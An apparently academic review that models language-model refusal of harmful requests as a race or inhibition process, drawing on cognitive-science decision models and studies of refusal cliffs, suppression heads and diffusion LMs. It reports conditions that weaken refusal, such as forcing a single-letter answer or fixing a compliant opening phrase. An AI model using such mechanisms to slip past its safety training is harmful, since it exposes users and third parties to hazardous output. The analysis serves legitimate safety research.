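Several studies have compared the length of models' reasoning with human response times. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) used eight pairs of harder and easier arithmetic conditions, and people took longer on the harder condition in every pair. GPT-OSS-120B followed the human pattern in detail. When problems were written in digits, sums that required carrying led to significantly longer response times in people and significantly longer reasoning in the model at all three settings of reasoning effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) asked people and models to choose the best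 explanation. Longer questions took people longer to read, but the correlation between GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning length and human response times remained highly significant after controlling for question length.

The length of a model's reasoning does not track human response times on every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built around invented words. The model o4-mini wrote more tokens on items that took people longer, but the study found no general correspondence across reasoning models. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) studied content moderation dilemmas, which are closer to refusal because they involve judging whether something should be allowed. It cautions that a correlation between response times and reasoning length does not show that people and models use the same algorithm.

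Tokens are poor units for a race, though token counts probably measure difficulty reasonably well on some tasks. One sentence may restate the request while the next settles the outcome. Style also matters, since a wordy model's first fifty tokens contain much less content than a terse model's. Some refusal studies rescale every reasoning text from 0 to 100, which makes texts easier to compare but hides how long each stage took.

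Another option is to locate the point in the response where the outcome becomes fixed. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) remove the end of a response, let the model write it again, and check whether the new text has the same feature. If a refusal always comes back when the last 20 tokens are removed, but only half the time when the last 40 are removed, it became fixed between those two points. Yamaguchi and colleagues apply the same logic when they resample from partial reasoning texts.

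Li and colleagues prove that such sudden shifts, also called critical windows, can arise whenever generation narrows from a broad set of possible texts to a smaller one. The result covers token-by-token and diffusion models and does not require competing processes or a threshold. In tests on maths and reasoning problems, these windows often coincided with mistakes. A race might produce the abrupt drop in variation after R1-Llama-8B's first sentence, but the drop is not evidence for a race, because this kind of narrowing can cause sudden shifts without one.

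A small calculation helps to separate the chance of refusal from an internal refusal signal. Let q be the probability that a model will eventually refuse, given the text so far. Averaged over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, the new value of q must equal the old one:

q(text) = Σ P(token) × q(text + token)

Suppose q is 0.6 and the model is equally likely to write either of two openings. If one raises q to 0.9, the other must lower it to 0.3. A token that the model is certain to write can't change q.

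In the refusal cliff, the closing tokens are fixed once the reasoning has ended, so a fall in the refusal score across them can't mean that refusal became less likely there. Either the model's internal state has changed, or the probe fits one position better than another. The choice to stop reasoning can change q, but on average the rises and falls cancel out. If the average refusal score across all sampled responses falls, the score was not an accurate forecast of refusal before the fall. The computation at the closing tokens could still be essential to the answer, and interfering with it could change the outcome.

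Sampling creates a further difficulty for using tokens as a measure of time. In a standard race model, random noise can push one option ahead, but the stimulus stays the same. In a language model, each sampled token becomes part of the input, so a chance choice changes the evidence for everything that follows. If R1-Llama-8B happens to begin by treating a harmful request as its own task, the next sentence builds on that. A small early difference can grow until the outcome looks inevitable, even if refusal and compliance were equally likely at the start. Any race model of refusal that uses tokens as its clock would have to include this feedback.

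### Denoising steps as time

Diffusion language models separate when a word appears from where it appears in the response. A typical one starts with a row of masked positions. At each denoising step, it predicts a word for every masked position, commits some of those predictions, and leaves the other positions masked for the next step. A researcher can therefore watch "sorry" and "sure" compete for the same position over many steps, which ordinary generation does not allow.

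Steps still don't measure progress uniformly, because each position finishes at its own time. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) counts a token as stable once its top prediction has stayed the same for three consecutive steps. It found uneven progress across tokens on 1,319 maths problems. Once a word is committed, it influences the predictions for all the others, much as a sampled token does in an ordinary model.

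*Beyond Token Positions* followed refusal through this process in two safety-trained models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. To find refusal words, it compared each model with its base version on harmful requests and kept words that safety training had made more likely. It excluded words that were also common in answers to programming tasks, then tracked the rest over the first 16 positions of each response.

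| Model and outcome | Responses with a refusal signal | Responses that committed a refusal word | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, harmful answer | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answer | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, harmful answer | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answer | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

A response had a refusal signal if a refusal word was the top prediction at any of these positions at any step. Persistence is the longest run of consecutive steps in which the total probability of refusal words stayed above a threshold before the model committed the position. The study concludes that refusal usually appears even when the final answer is harmful, but is too weak or brief for the model to commit to it.

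The signal rates may be too high. Dream's list of refusal words includes "really", "information" and "Important", which could easily begin or appear in a helpful answer. Comparing the list with programming tasks would not remove these words, because they are uncommon in code. The thresholds for persistence are also very low, about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream, so a refusal signal could count as persistent without ever being close to winning. A signal also has less time to persist when its position is committed early, so short persistence may partly be a result of early compliance and not its cause.

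The study's interventions give better evidence that timing matters. Fixing a refusal sentence at the start of the response before denoising began cut the harmful compliance rate of LLaDA's base version from 86.3% to 7.7%. Placing the sentence three quarters of the way through the response still cut the rate to 41.9%. Committing to a refusal early in denoising therefore had an effect even when the sentence appeared late in the response, although the safety classifier may also have judged some responses more leniently because they contained a refusal. Fixing a compliant phrase in the safety-trained models' responses raised their harmful compliance rates.

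In another test, the study committed a single refusal word at a chosen step between 1 and 64. In the base models, the benefit faded after about step 8. The intervention only took place if a refusal word was the top prediction at that step, so the decline may reflect fewer interventions at later steps as well as a point of no return. Reporting how often the intervention took place at each step would show whether timing alone explains the decline.

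The study's safety method, which locks in a refusal word once refusal has led for three steps in a row, gives a rough estimate of how often refusal takes the lead and then loses it. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the method lowered harmful compliance from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream. If every locked-in word led to a refusal, a lost lead would account for about a fifth of LLaDA's harmful answers and about half of Dream's. In the rest, refusal may never have led for three steps in a row, or the model may have complied despite the locked-in word.

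## Refusal and compliance as competing accumulators

The race explanation must specify what counts as time, such as layers or tokens, and what builds up over that time. Accumulator models, also called sequential-sampling models, describe several ways this buildup could work. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues compare six of these models in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*. The models differ mainly in whether the two options share one running total and, if they have separate totals, whether those totals can suppress each other.

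### One total between two bounds

The diffusion model keeps a single total, x, of the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other. In a short time dt, it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

where v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds up, and s dW is random noise with variance s² dt. The total begins at a starting point, x₀, and the person responds when it reaches one of two thresholds. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, describe drift as the quality of the information. In a memory test, for example, a word that participants studied three times would have a higher drift than a word they studied once. The starting point reflects a preference that exists before any evidence arrives, and the distance between the thresholds reflects how cautious the person is.

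To apply this to refusal, let positive values of x favour refusal and put the thresholds at z and −z. If x starts at 0, the formulas that Bogacz and colleagues give become

P(compliance) = 1/(1 + e^(2vz/s²))

mean time = (z/v) × tanh(vz/s²)

With a drift of 0.1 per layer, noise of 0.5 and thresholds at ±2.5, a model would refuse 88% of the time and take 19 layers on average to decide. With thresholds at ±1.25, it would decide in about 6 layers on average but refuse only 73% of the time. Multiplying the drift, noise and thresholds by the same number changes neither the refusal rate nor the number of layers, so choices and decision times determine only the ratios between these parameters.

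A bias can take two forms in this model. If one response is correct more often than the other, people may move their starting point towards it, or they may shift the drift so that the same evidence counts more in its favour. Ratcliff and McKoon explain that response times can distinguish the two. Moving the starting point considerably changes both the fastest and the slowest response times, whereas shifting the drift mainly changes the slowest.

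Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, point out that the standard diffusion model assumes evidence arrives at a constant rate. They also recommend using the model only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds, which excludes reasoning tasks. One pass through a language model's layers might count as a single stage, but several paragraphs of reasoning clearly do not.

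### Independent racers

A race model gives each option its own process, and the first to finish determines what happens next. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) call this a "winner-takes-all" rule and treat evidence accumulators as a special case, in which a process finishes when it has gathered a threshold amount of evidence. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, proposed a particularly simple version, the linear ballistic accumulator. Each accumulator starts at k and rises in a straight line at rate d until it reaches the threshold b, which takes

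(b − k)/d

The model has no moment-to-moment noise, so the starting point and the rate determine each accumulator's path. Both vary randomly from trial to trial and independently for each accumulator. Brown and Heathcote showed that this variation is enough to account for the main patterns in five published experiments, including the relative speed of correct and incorrect responses.

For example, suppose the threshold is 10. Refusal starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 per layer, so it would reach the threshold after 16 layers. Compliance rises by only 0.4 per layer but starts at 5, so it gets there after 12.5 layers and wins. By then refusal is at 8.25 and still rising.

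The linear ballistic accumulator suits language models better than the diffusion model does in one respect. It varies only from trial to trial, and forward passes likewise vary only because prompts differ. It fits text generation less well. Brown and Heathcote note that a fixed path may be unrealistic if the stimulus changes dramatically during a decision, and each new sentence of reasoning changes what the language model is responding to.

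### Racers that inhibit one another

In the leaky competing accumulator, which Usher and McClelland (2001) introduced in *The time course of perceptual choice*, each total slowly decays and also pushes the other down. Bogacz and colleagues use a simplified version. With R for refusal and C for compliance, it is

dR = (I_R − kR − wC) dt + s dW_R

dC = (I_C − kC − wR) dt + s dW_C

where I_R and I_C are the incoming evidence, k is the rate of decay (the leak) and w is the strength of the inhibition. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in refusal's lead, D = R − C:

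dD = [(w − k)D + I_R − I_C] dt + noise

If the leak and the inhibition are equally strong, the lead behaves like the single total in the diffusion model. If the leak is stronger, old evidence fades and recent evidence counts most. If the inhibition is stronger, any lead grows on its own, so early evidence counts most.

The losing total can fall in this model, whereas it would keep rising in an independent race with no leak. Suppose there is no noise, k and w are both 0.25, and refusal receives 1.0 unit of evidence per layer while compliance receives 1.2. Refusal rises to about 1.5 by layer 5, then falls to 0.2 by layer 20, while compliance climbs to 4.2.

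### A fixed deadline

The fixed number of layers in an ordinary language model acts as a deadline. Bogacz and colleagues call the equivalent experiment the interrogation paradigm: the participant has to answer at a set time, and the response depends on which option is ahead. After t layers, x follows a normal distribution with mean x₀ + vt and standard deviation s√t. The probability that refusal is ahead is therefore

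P(refusal) = Φ((x₀ + vt)/(s√t))

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. Bogacz and colleagues give the formula for a total that starts at zero, and adding x₀ simply moves the mean.

Compliance becomes more likely if the total starts biased towards it or if evidence for refusal arrives late. With a drift of 0.1 per layer, noise of 0.5 and 25 layers, the final total has a mean and standard deviation of 2.5, and refusal wins 84% of the time. If the total starts at −2.5, biased towards compliance, the mean falls to 0 and refusal wins 50% of the time. If it starts at zero but evidence for refusal arrives only in the last nine layers, the mean is 0.9 and refusal wins 64% of the time.

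The table shows how often refusal would be ahead if the model had to answer earlier. The last column adds a case where the evidence is present throughout but weak, with a drift of 0.036.

| Layers completed | Even start, full evidence | Start at −2.5 | Evidence only in the last nine layers | Weak evidence throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2% | 50% | 56% |
| 9 | 73% | 14% | 50% | 59% |
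| 16 | 79% | 33% | 50% | 61% |
| 25 | 84% | 50% | 64% | 64% |

Late evidence and weak evidence for refusal give the same final refusal rate, although they differ at earlier layers. We also can't tell from the final rate whether the model keeps one running total of evidence or two. If two independent accumulators run until the deadline and the higher one determines the choice, the difference between them follows the same diffusion equation as a single total, so the choices are the same in both cases.

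The results depend heavily on what the noise represents. The 64% figure assumes that noise affects all 25 layers. If it affected only the last nine, as the evidence does, the standard deviation would be 1.5 and refusal would win 73% of the time. In a deterministic forward pass, the variation might instead come from differences in drift between requests. If drift had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across requests, and nothing else varied, refusal would be ahead on 84% of requests at every layer. Extra layers would not help, because they average out only random fluctuations, and each request's drift is fixed.

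People show a similar effect of late evidence. *LATER models of neural decision behavior in choice tasks* (Noorani, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants had to look at a dot of one colour and ignore a dot of another. Their fastest eye movements were as likely to be wrong as right. Correct and incorrect responses began to diverge only about 60 ms later, which Noorani attributes to the time colour information takes to reach the cortex. In Noorani's preferred model, one process responds to any dot and can finish before colour has any influence. A language model's general tendency to answer requests could play the same role, with information about harm arriving later, but this is only an analogy.

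### Matching the race to refusal failures

In the race explanation, a model answers a harmful request because compliance reaches a threshold first, or is ahead when the model has to produce a token. The next table lists what each parameter might correspond to. These correspondences are interpretations, since none of the refusal studies measured the parameters.

| Parameter | In a choice experiment | Possible counterpart in refusal |
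|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Preference before the evidence arrives | A general tendency to answer, or the opening of the response |
| Drift | Average rate at which evidence builds up | How strongly each layer or sentence favours refusal over compliance |
| Threshold | Evidence needed for a response | A point of no return in the reasoning |
| Noise | Random fluctuation in the evidence | Random sampling of tokens, or differences between requests |

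Some evidence suggests that different components push toward refusal and toward compliance. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that some attention heads promote refusal and others promote continuing the text.

An opening "Okay" could act as a starting bias towards compliance. In Yang and colleagues' example, "Okay", "okay" and "Alright" together have a probability of 73% two layers before the end and 94% one layer before it. On the race interpretation, these words win a fast competition across layers, which gives compliance a head start in a slower competition across tokens. However, the same words come before both refusals and harmful answers. A bias that is nearly always present could lower the overall refusal rate, but it can't explain why a model refuses one request and answers another.

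The bias should also matter less as reasoning goes on. In the fixed-deadline example, starting at −2.5 reduces refusal from 84% to 50% after 25 steps, but only from 98% to 93% after 100. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Gao, Tortell and McClelland make the related point that ideal decision-makers should lean towards the option with the larger reward, but less strongly as their sensitivity to the evidence grows over time. In R1-Llama-8B, the opening sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested often determined the outcome despite the reasoning that followed. This looks more like a lasting change in drift, or a threshold that the model reaches early, than a starting bias whose effect fades.

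The recurrent-depth model Ouro-1.4B-Thinking provides a different kind of evidence for a starting bias, because Azizi and colleagues could change its deadline by varying the number of loops. The model refused 31% of harmful requests after one loop, then 71%, 86% and 87% after two, three and four. With an even start and evidence that favours refusal, the formula cannot give less than 50%, so the 31% requires a starting bias towards compliance. Setting x₀/s to −1.27 and v/s to 0.95 per loop gives 37%, 67%, 82% and 90%, which is fairly close. But this is a weak test, because it fits two parameters to only four results, and more than half of the answers after one loop were garbled.

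Longer reasoning could give compliance more time to build up, which would explain why Yin and colleagues found more refusals when they cut the reasoning short. This requires a drift that favours compliance and a starting point that favours refusal. With x₀ at 2.5 and a drift of −0.1, refusal would be ahead 98% of the time after 4 steps, 50% after 25 and 7% after 100. Ri and colleagues found that shortening the reasoning also increased refusals of harmless requests, which fits this version because a starting point that favours refusal would affect those requests too.

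However, an opening "Okay" is supposed to move the starting point toward compliance. If both the starting point (−2.5) and the drift (−0.1) favoured compliance, refusal would be ahead at most about 2% of the time, and shortening the reasoning would hardly help. The drift could change direction, perhaps because the reasoning first identifies the harm and then justifies complying, but a race model whose drift can change freely would fit almost any result. Explaining GPT-OSS-20B already requires a drift toward refusal, since it gave fewer harmful answers when it reasoned for longer.

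### Gradual accumulation

The best evidence for accumulation comes from GPT-OSS-20B, in which the outcome settled gradually over the reasoning. The diffusion model predicts fairly precisely how gradual this should be. For a request with an even chance of refusal, no drift and constant noise, resampling from the start gives outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.5, if refusal counts as 0 and compliance as 1. Halfway through, the chance of refusal depends on the path so far and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so resampling from there gives an average standard deviation of π/8, or about 0.39. Most of the settling should therefore happen in the second half, unless the total reaches a threshold first.

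Yamaguchi and colleagues did not compare the spread they measured in GPT-OSS-20B with an accumulator model. The early drop in R1-Llama-8B doesn't fit steady accumulation. To produce that drop, an accumulator would need a much larger step at the first sentence, or a threshold so low that one sentence often reaches it.

Slow accumulation also has difficulty explaining why the outcome is predictable so early. Ri and colleagues found that the activation at the first reasoning token predicts the outcome well. In a diffusion process with no drift, the change in x over the first 1% of the time has a correlation of only 0.1 with the change over the whole period. A linear ballistic accumulator would easily produce such early predictability, since its starting points and rates fix the outcome from the beginning. But Ri and colleagues generated only one response per prompt, so their probe may have detected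 differences between prompts, such as how strongly each one favours refusal. Sampling several responses to each prompt and testing whether the first token predicts which ones will be refusals would separate these differences from those that arise during generation.

Accumulator models can describe language models in other tasks. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a game with four buttons, one of which produced red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the biased one. With extended reasoning, the models' success rates rose by an estimated 40 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest games, which suggests they used the additional evidence.

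Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model of how each player combined evidence across rounds. Its memory parameter, β, is 0 for perfect accumulation, positive for a "forgetful" player who favours recent evidence, and negative for a "stubborn" one who favours early evidence. If β is 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts 37% as much as the latest evidence, and if it is −0.2, evidence from the sixth round counts 37% as much as evidence from the first. β is similar to the balance between leak and inhibition in the leaky competing accumulator.

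The researchers also found that activations in GPT-OSS-20B followed the changes that the fitted model predicted from round to round. This language model, whose refusals settle gradually, can evidently represent something like accumulated evidence. But the game, unlike a harmful request, supplies evidence in separate rounds of known strength. To fit the same model to refusal, researchers would need to measure how much each sentence of reasoning should count for or against refusing. R1-Llama-8B might then prove "stubborn", because its opening sentence has so much influence.

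### The loser's signal

In an independent race, the loser is unaffected when the winner reaches the threshold. In the earlier example, refusal was at 8.25 out of 10 and still rising when compliance won. This model therefore doesn't predict the refusal cliff, in which the refusal signal stays on a plateau and then collapses just before the answer. This is the main objection to a simple race explanation of the cliff.

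A possible reply is that the probe did not measure refusal alone. Because it learned to tell refusals from normal answers, it can read the difference between refusal and compliance on a single axis, for example as

score = σ(R − C)

If R stays at 8 while C rises from 5 to 11, the score drops from 0.95 to 0.05. The probe would show a collapse even though the refusal total had not changed. But the score would drop just as much if C stayed at 5 and R fell from 8 to 2, so the reply shows that a race is possible but gives no evidence that one occurs.

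The reply also has to explain why the score drops so suddenly. A steady rise in compliance fits the measured scores poorly. The rise could stay hidden at first because σ flattens out at high values, but R − C would have to start close to 100 for the score to fall from 0.95 to 0.12 within the last 5% of the text. The score also rises before the plateau, which a steady fall in R − C would not produce. Compliance would instead have to surge at the closing template tokens, perhaps because they signal that the answer is about to begin. A race can include such a surge, but the closing tokens would then explain more of the result than the slow build-up before them.

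Alternatively, the decision may be over before the score drops. Accumulator models describe a decision until one total reaches its threshold, and they need not specify what happens to the losing total afterwards. If R1-Llama-8B often commits to a choice in its first sentence, a drop at the closing tokens might be part of switching from reasoning to answering. This would answer the objection to the race model but leave the cliff unexplained.

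The leaky competing accumulator fits the observed pattern more closely. When inhibition is stronger than the leak, a small lead for compliance grows faster and faster, so refusal can plateau for a long time and then fall steeply. But in this model refusal falls because compliance suppresses it, so this version of the race explanation is a form of the inhibition explanation.

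## Refusal failure as a failure of inhibition

One process inhibits another if it makes the other less active than it would otherwise be. This happens in the leaky competing accumulator but not in an independent race. To find out whether it happens between refusal and compliance, we would have to change one process and measure the effect on the other.

Token probabilities are a poor measure of inhibition because they must add up to 100%, so a rise in one token's probability always lowers the combined probability of the others. If the logit of "Sorry" rises from 2 to 3 while that of "Sure" stays at 1, the probability of "Sure" falls from 27% to 12%.

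### How a stop process could act

Researchers can observe inhibition more directly in monkeys. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* (Schall, 2013) reviews experiments in which monkeys had to cancel eye movements. In two brain areas that control gaze, movement neurons fire faster and faster after a target appears, and the eyes move when the firing rate reaches a threshold. When a monkey cancelled the movement, the firing rate began to rise as usual but fell just before the stop-signal reaction time had passed. The inhibition probably comes from fixation neurons, which help hold the gaze still.

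This created a puzzle, because the independent race model describes behaviour well even though the neurons clearly interact. Boucher and colleagues resolved it with a small network of one go unit and one stop unit. Leaving out some details, their activities G and S change by

dG = (I_G − aS) dt + noise

dS = (I_S − bG) dt + noise

where I_G and I_S are the inputs, and a and b are the strengths of the inhibition. The response occurs if G reaches a threshold. According to Schall, the network matched both the behaviour and the neural recordings only if the stop unit acted on the go unit late and strongly.

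For example, a go unit whose activation rises by 0.2 per millisecond towards a threshold of 100 would respond after 500 ms. If the stop signal comes at 200 ms, and the stop unit stays inactive for 180 ms before shutting the go unit down, the go unit's activation reaches 76 and then collapses. Any response that finishes within those 180 ms is unaffected, as in an independent race. If the stop unit instead acted at once but only halved the go unit's growth rate, the response would still occur, at 800 ms. Bissett and colleagues considered this kind of weak inhibition as an explanation for unusually slow escaped responses.

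Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues developed a rival account, the blocked-input model, in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain 2.0*. In this model, the stop process cuts off the go unit's input, so I_G drops to zero. In the example, a go unit without leak would then stay at 76 instead of collapsing, but it would never reach 100.

A refusal signal in a language model could weaken with or without being suppressed. Within one token position, each layer adds to the residual stream, so a refusal signal stays there unless another component writes the opposite, although its share of the total can shrink as other information accumulates. Each new token, however, starts without that signal and has to collect information about the harm through attention. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if it attends more to an instruction such as "Write", it has less attention left for the harmful words. The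 signal could then be weak at the new token even though nothing had suppressed it.

Yin and colleagues' head ablations count against blocked input as the explanation for the refusal cliff, although blocked input could produce such a drop from one token to the next. Removing some heads increased refusal, which should not have happened if those heads had merely stopped carrying information about the harm. The increase suggests that they actively suppressed refusal or promoted compliance.

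### Automatic and deliberate stopping

Some inhibition happens without any intention to stop. When something irrelevant flashes on a screen, people briefly make fewer eye movements, starting about 70 to 100 ms after the flash, then make the delayed ones. This happens even when experimenters tell them to ignore the flash.

Bompas, Campbell and Sumner (2020) propose in *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain* that deliberate stopping begins with this automatic pause. In their model, units for competing eye movements suppress one another (lateral inhibition). Any new visual signal produces a brief automatic input. A signal that matters for the task also produces a slower, sustained input, which can cancel the delayed movement.

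The model predicts that a signal starts to affect eye movements at the same time whether people have to stop in response to it or ignore it. Bompas and colleagues tested this in three experiments that used the same signals and participants but changed the instruction. They conclude that the automatic pause accounts for a large part of stopping when the signal is visual. They also predicted stopping with model settings taken from simpler tasks, without adjusting them to the stopping data.

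A similar test for refusal could pair requests that share alarming words, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a frozen computer program. If the model reacts automatically to these words, the refusal signal should rise equally for both requests at first and differ only in later layers or tokens. Some harmful answers might then occur when the automatic reaction is normal but later processing fails to sustain it.

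*A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2018) distinguishes general from selective inhibition. In the model, conflict between two responses temporarily makes every response harder to start. Other pathways then suppress the habitual response and support the one the task requires. General inhibition would help refusal only by allowing more time, because refusing is also a response and would be held back too.

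### Three kinds of inhibition failure

Refusal might fail to stop compliance for three quite different reasons, each of which would leave a different pattern inside the model.

| What goes wrong | Refusal signal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal never starts to inhibit compliance | Can stay high throughout | Develops as for a harmless request |
| Refusal inhibits compliance too weakly or too late | Can stay high throughout | Slows or dips, but still wins |
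| Something inhibits refusal | Rises, then falls | May not change at all |

If inhibition never starts, that is a trigger failure. It can produce the same refusal signal as weak or late inhibition, so a refusal probe alone can't distinguish them. *Beyond Token Positions* found that refusal words briefly became more probable than compliance words in nearly all the harmful answers it examined. This could reflect weak inhibition, but because probabilities sum to one, a rise for refusal words would lower the probability of compliance words even if refusal didn't inhibit compliance.

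The refusal suppression heads are evidence about the last row of the table. In the stop-signal task, the stop process inhibits the response, but Yin and colleagues propose that these heads inhibit refusal, the counterpart of the stop process. This calls for a different remedy. Strengthening refusal's effect on compliance would help if refusal inhibited compliance too weakly, but it might achieve little if other heads removed the refusal signal first.

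We could also treat "I'm sorry" as the response and the suppression heads as the process that cancels it. The cliff would then resemble the inhibition in the interactive race, which also comes late and acts strongly. However, the timing could be a problem. Schall gives two criteria for concluding that a neuron helps control a movement. The neuron must fire differently when the animal makes the movement than when the animal withholds it, and the difference must appear before the stop-signal reaction time has passed. Very few neurons in two other areas that researchers had linked to eye movements met the second criterion.

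To meet the criteria, suppression heads would have to produce different output on harmful requests that the model refuses than on those it answers, and this difference would have to appear before the outcome is settled. Yin and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the probe at the cliff, which tests neither requirement. The second may be hard to meet in R1-Llama-8B, because the first sentence of reasoning settled the outcome for many of the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. On such prompts, a head that acts only at the closing tokens would normally act too late to explain the outcome.

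### Why refusal and compliance rates are not enough

Suppose that a model can refuse or comply, with logits z_R and z_C. Under softmax, the odds between them are

P(refuse)/P(comply) = e^(z_R − z_C)

The odds of refusal versus compliance depend only on the difference between their logits, so lowering z_R by 2 has the same effect as raising z_C by 2. If every response counts as either a refusal or compliance, data on how often each occurs cannot show whether the model suppressed refusal or boosted compliance.

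A third, neutral response, whose logit neither change affects, can separate the two. Suppose the model starts with logits of 2 for refusing, 1 for complying and 0 for the neutral response.

| Change | Refuse | Comply | Neutral | Refuse-to-comply odds | Comply-to-neutral odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Refusal lowered by 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Compliance raised by 2 | 26% | 71% | 4% | 0.37 | 20 |
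| Refusal lowered by 1, compliance raised by 1 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.37 | 7.4 |

Suppressing refusal, boosting compliance, and a mixture of the two all shift the odds from favouring refusal to favouring compliance by the same amount. They differ in their effect on the comply-to-neutral odds, which stay at 2.7 when refusal is suppressed, rise to 20 when compliance is boosted, and fall in between for the mixture. The general brake that Wiecki and Frank describe would lower both refusal and compliance relative to the neutral response without changing the odds between them.

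The method depends on choosing a truly neutral response. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so lowering the refusal logit by 2 is equivalent to raising both the compliance and neutral logits by 2. A clarifying question could be too similar to a refusal. Joad and colleagues found that steering towards the kind of refusal that follows a vague request also increased safety refusals. It would be safer to use several unrelated neutral responses and check that the odds among them stay constant, although this check would miss a change that shifted all their logits equally.

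The calculation is exact for a single choice of token after a fixed text. A whole response involves many such choices, so the odds of one type of response over another are harder to interpret as a difference between two logits. These odds still contain information that a count of harmful and harmless answers leaves out.

Yin and colleagues used such a two-way count, so the drop in harmful compliance they found after ablating heads fits two explanations. Those heads may have suppressed refusal, or they may have promoted compliance, like the heads that Deng and colleagues found to favour continuing the text.

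Yang and colleagues' account of the first token has the same ambiguity. They describe the dominance of "Okay" and "Alright" in the deep layers as suppression of refusal, based partly on these tokens' ranks. A rank is also relative, so "Sorry" falls from first place to third if two other words overtake it, even if its own logit stays the same.

### Multiple-choice questions as a test case

Multiple-choice questions give a model more than two possible outcomes. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares open-ended and multiple-choice versions of questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the open-ended questions most of the time. When the same questions came with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, it almost never refused and chose the correct letter about as often as for questions it never refused.

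The study then looked for attention heads that directly raised the logits of the letters A to D. It removed the ten strongest and measured next-token probabilities on questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 64 or 65%. The probability of "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals, rose from less than 1% to about 5%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers had little effect.

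The study concludes that selecting an answer competes with refusal. This is reasonable, but it does not establish that the heads suppress refusal. The heads were chosen because they promote all four answer letters, so removing them should lower all four logits. If we ignore the few other tokens, lowering the letters' logits by about 1.9 would raise the probability of "I" from 0.75% to 5%, even if its own logit did not change.

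Comparing "I" with a token that is neither a letter nor a refusal would help settle this. One candidate is "The", the most common first word in open-ended answers when the model did not refuse. If the odds of "I" to "The" stayed the same after ablation, the heads had probably only promoted the letters. If those odds rose, the heads had probably suppressed refusal, provided that they did not affect "The" directly.

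The order of the layers is another reason to doubt that these heads explain the missing refusals. For questions that the model usually refused, the cosine similarity between layer 11 activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version. In the multiple-choice version it was only about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 or so for harmless prompts. The answer letter became likely only at layers 15 to 18, and the ablated heads were in layers 24 to 31. Later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model processes a prompt, so something else must have weakened the refusal signal by layer 11.

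This looks more like blocked input, or a refusal process that barely starts, than late suppression. Cosine similarity can also fall because unrelated information makes an activation vector longer, so it would be useful to check the projection on the refusal direction too. The instruction to answer with only a letter was the main cause. Adding it lowered the probability of "I" from about 50% to 5%, whereas adding a sentence that described the task as multiple choice left it at 34 to 52%.

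The study also removed the refusal direction from the multiple-choice activations. This hardly changed the probabilities of the answer letters, so any remaining refusal signal was apparently not holding the answer back. The result fits the idea that inhibition never started better than the idea that it started and lost to compliance, although there was little signal left to remove.

The letters were much harder to remove by head ablation in Qwen3-8B than in Llama-3.1-8B, and refusal did not return in Qwen3-8B. The study therefore limits its causal claim to the Llama model. It is also unclear how far these results apply to ordinary harmful answers, which rarely consist of a single letter.

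### The same problem in a probe

At the refusal cliff, the probe's score could fall because refusal weakened or because compliance strengthened. This ambiguity also applies to individual heads, since Yin and colleagues used the same single-axis probe to rank them.

Suppose one head lowers refusal by 2 and another raises compliance by 2. If the probe measures refusal minus compliance, both heads lower its score by 2 and count as refusal suppression heads. But only the first head inhibits refusal. The second would belong in a race explanation, because it raises compliance without affecting refusal.

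Training the probe on a third class would give it a second axis. For each activation vector h, it would compute

z_R = w_R·h + b_R

z_C = w_C·h + b_C

z_N = w_N·h + b_N

for refusal, compliance and neutral responses. The comparisons to report are z_R − z_N and z_C − z_N. The head that suppresses refusal would lower the first of these differences by 2 and leave the second alone, while the head that promotes compliance would raise only the second.

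The training examples would have to be chosen as carefully as the neutral responses in the softmax test. Each class should include both harmful and harmless requests, because otherwise z_R − z_N might just measure harmfulness. Researchers would still have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

The refusal direction has a similar limitation. It is a single axis, the difference between two averages, so a lower projection could mean either weaker refusal or stronger compliance. Son and colleagues get further by separating the direction that safety refusals share with "I don't know" refusals from the parts specific to each type. Removing heads aligned with the part specific to "I don't know" refusals weakened that part more selectively than removing heads aligned with the shared direction. The same approach could separate heads that act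 on refusal from heads that act on compliance.

### Does removing a head show what it normally does?

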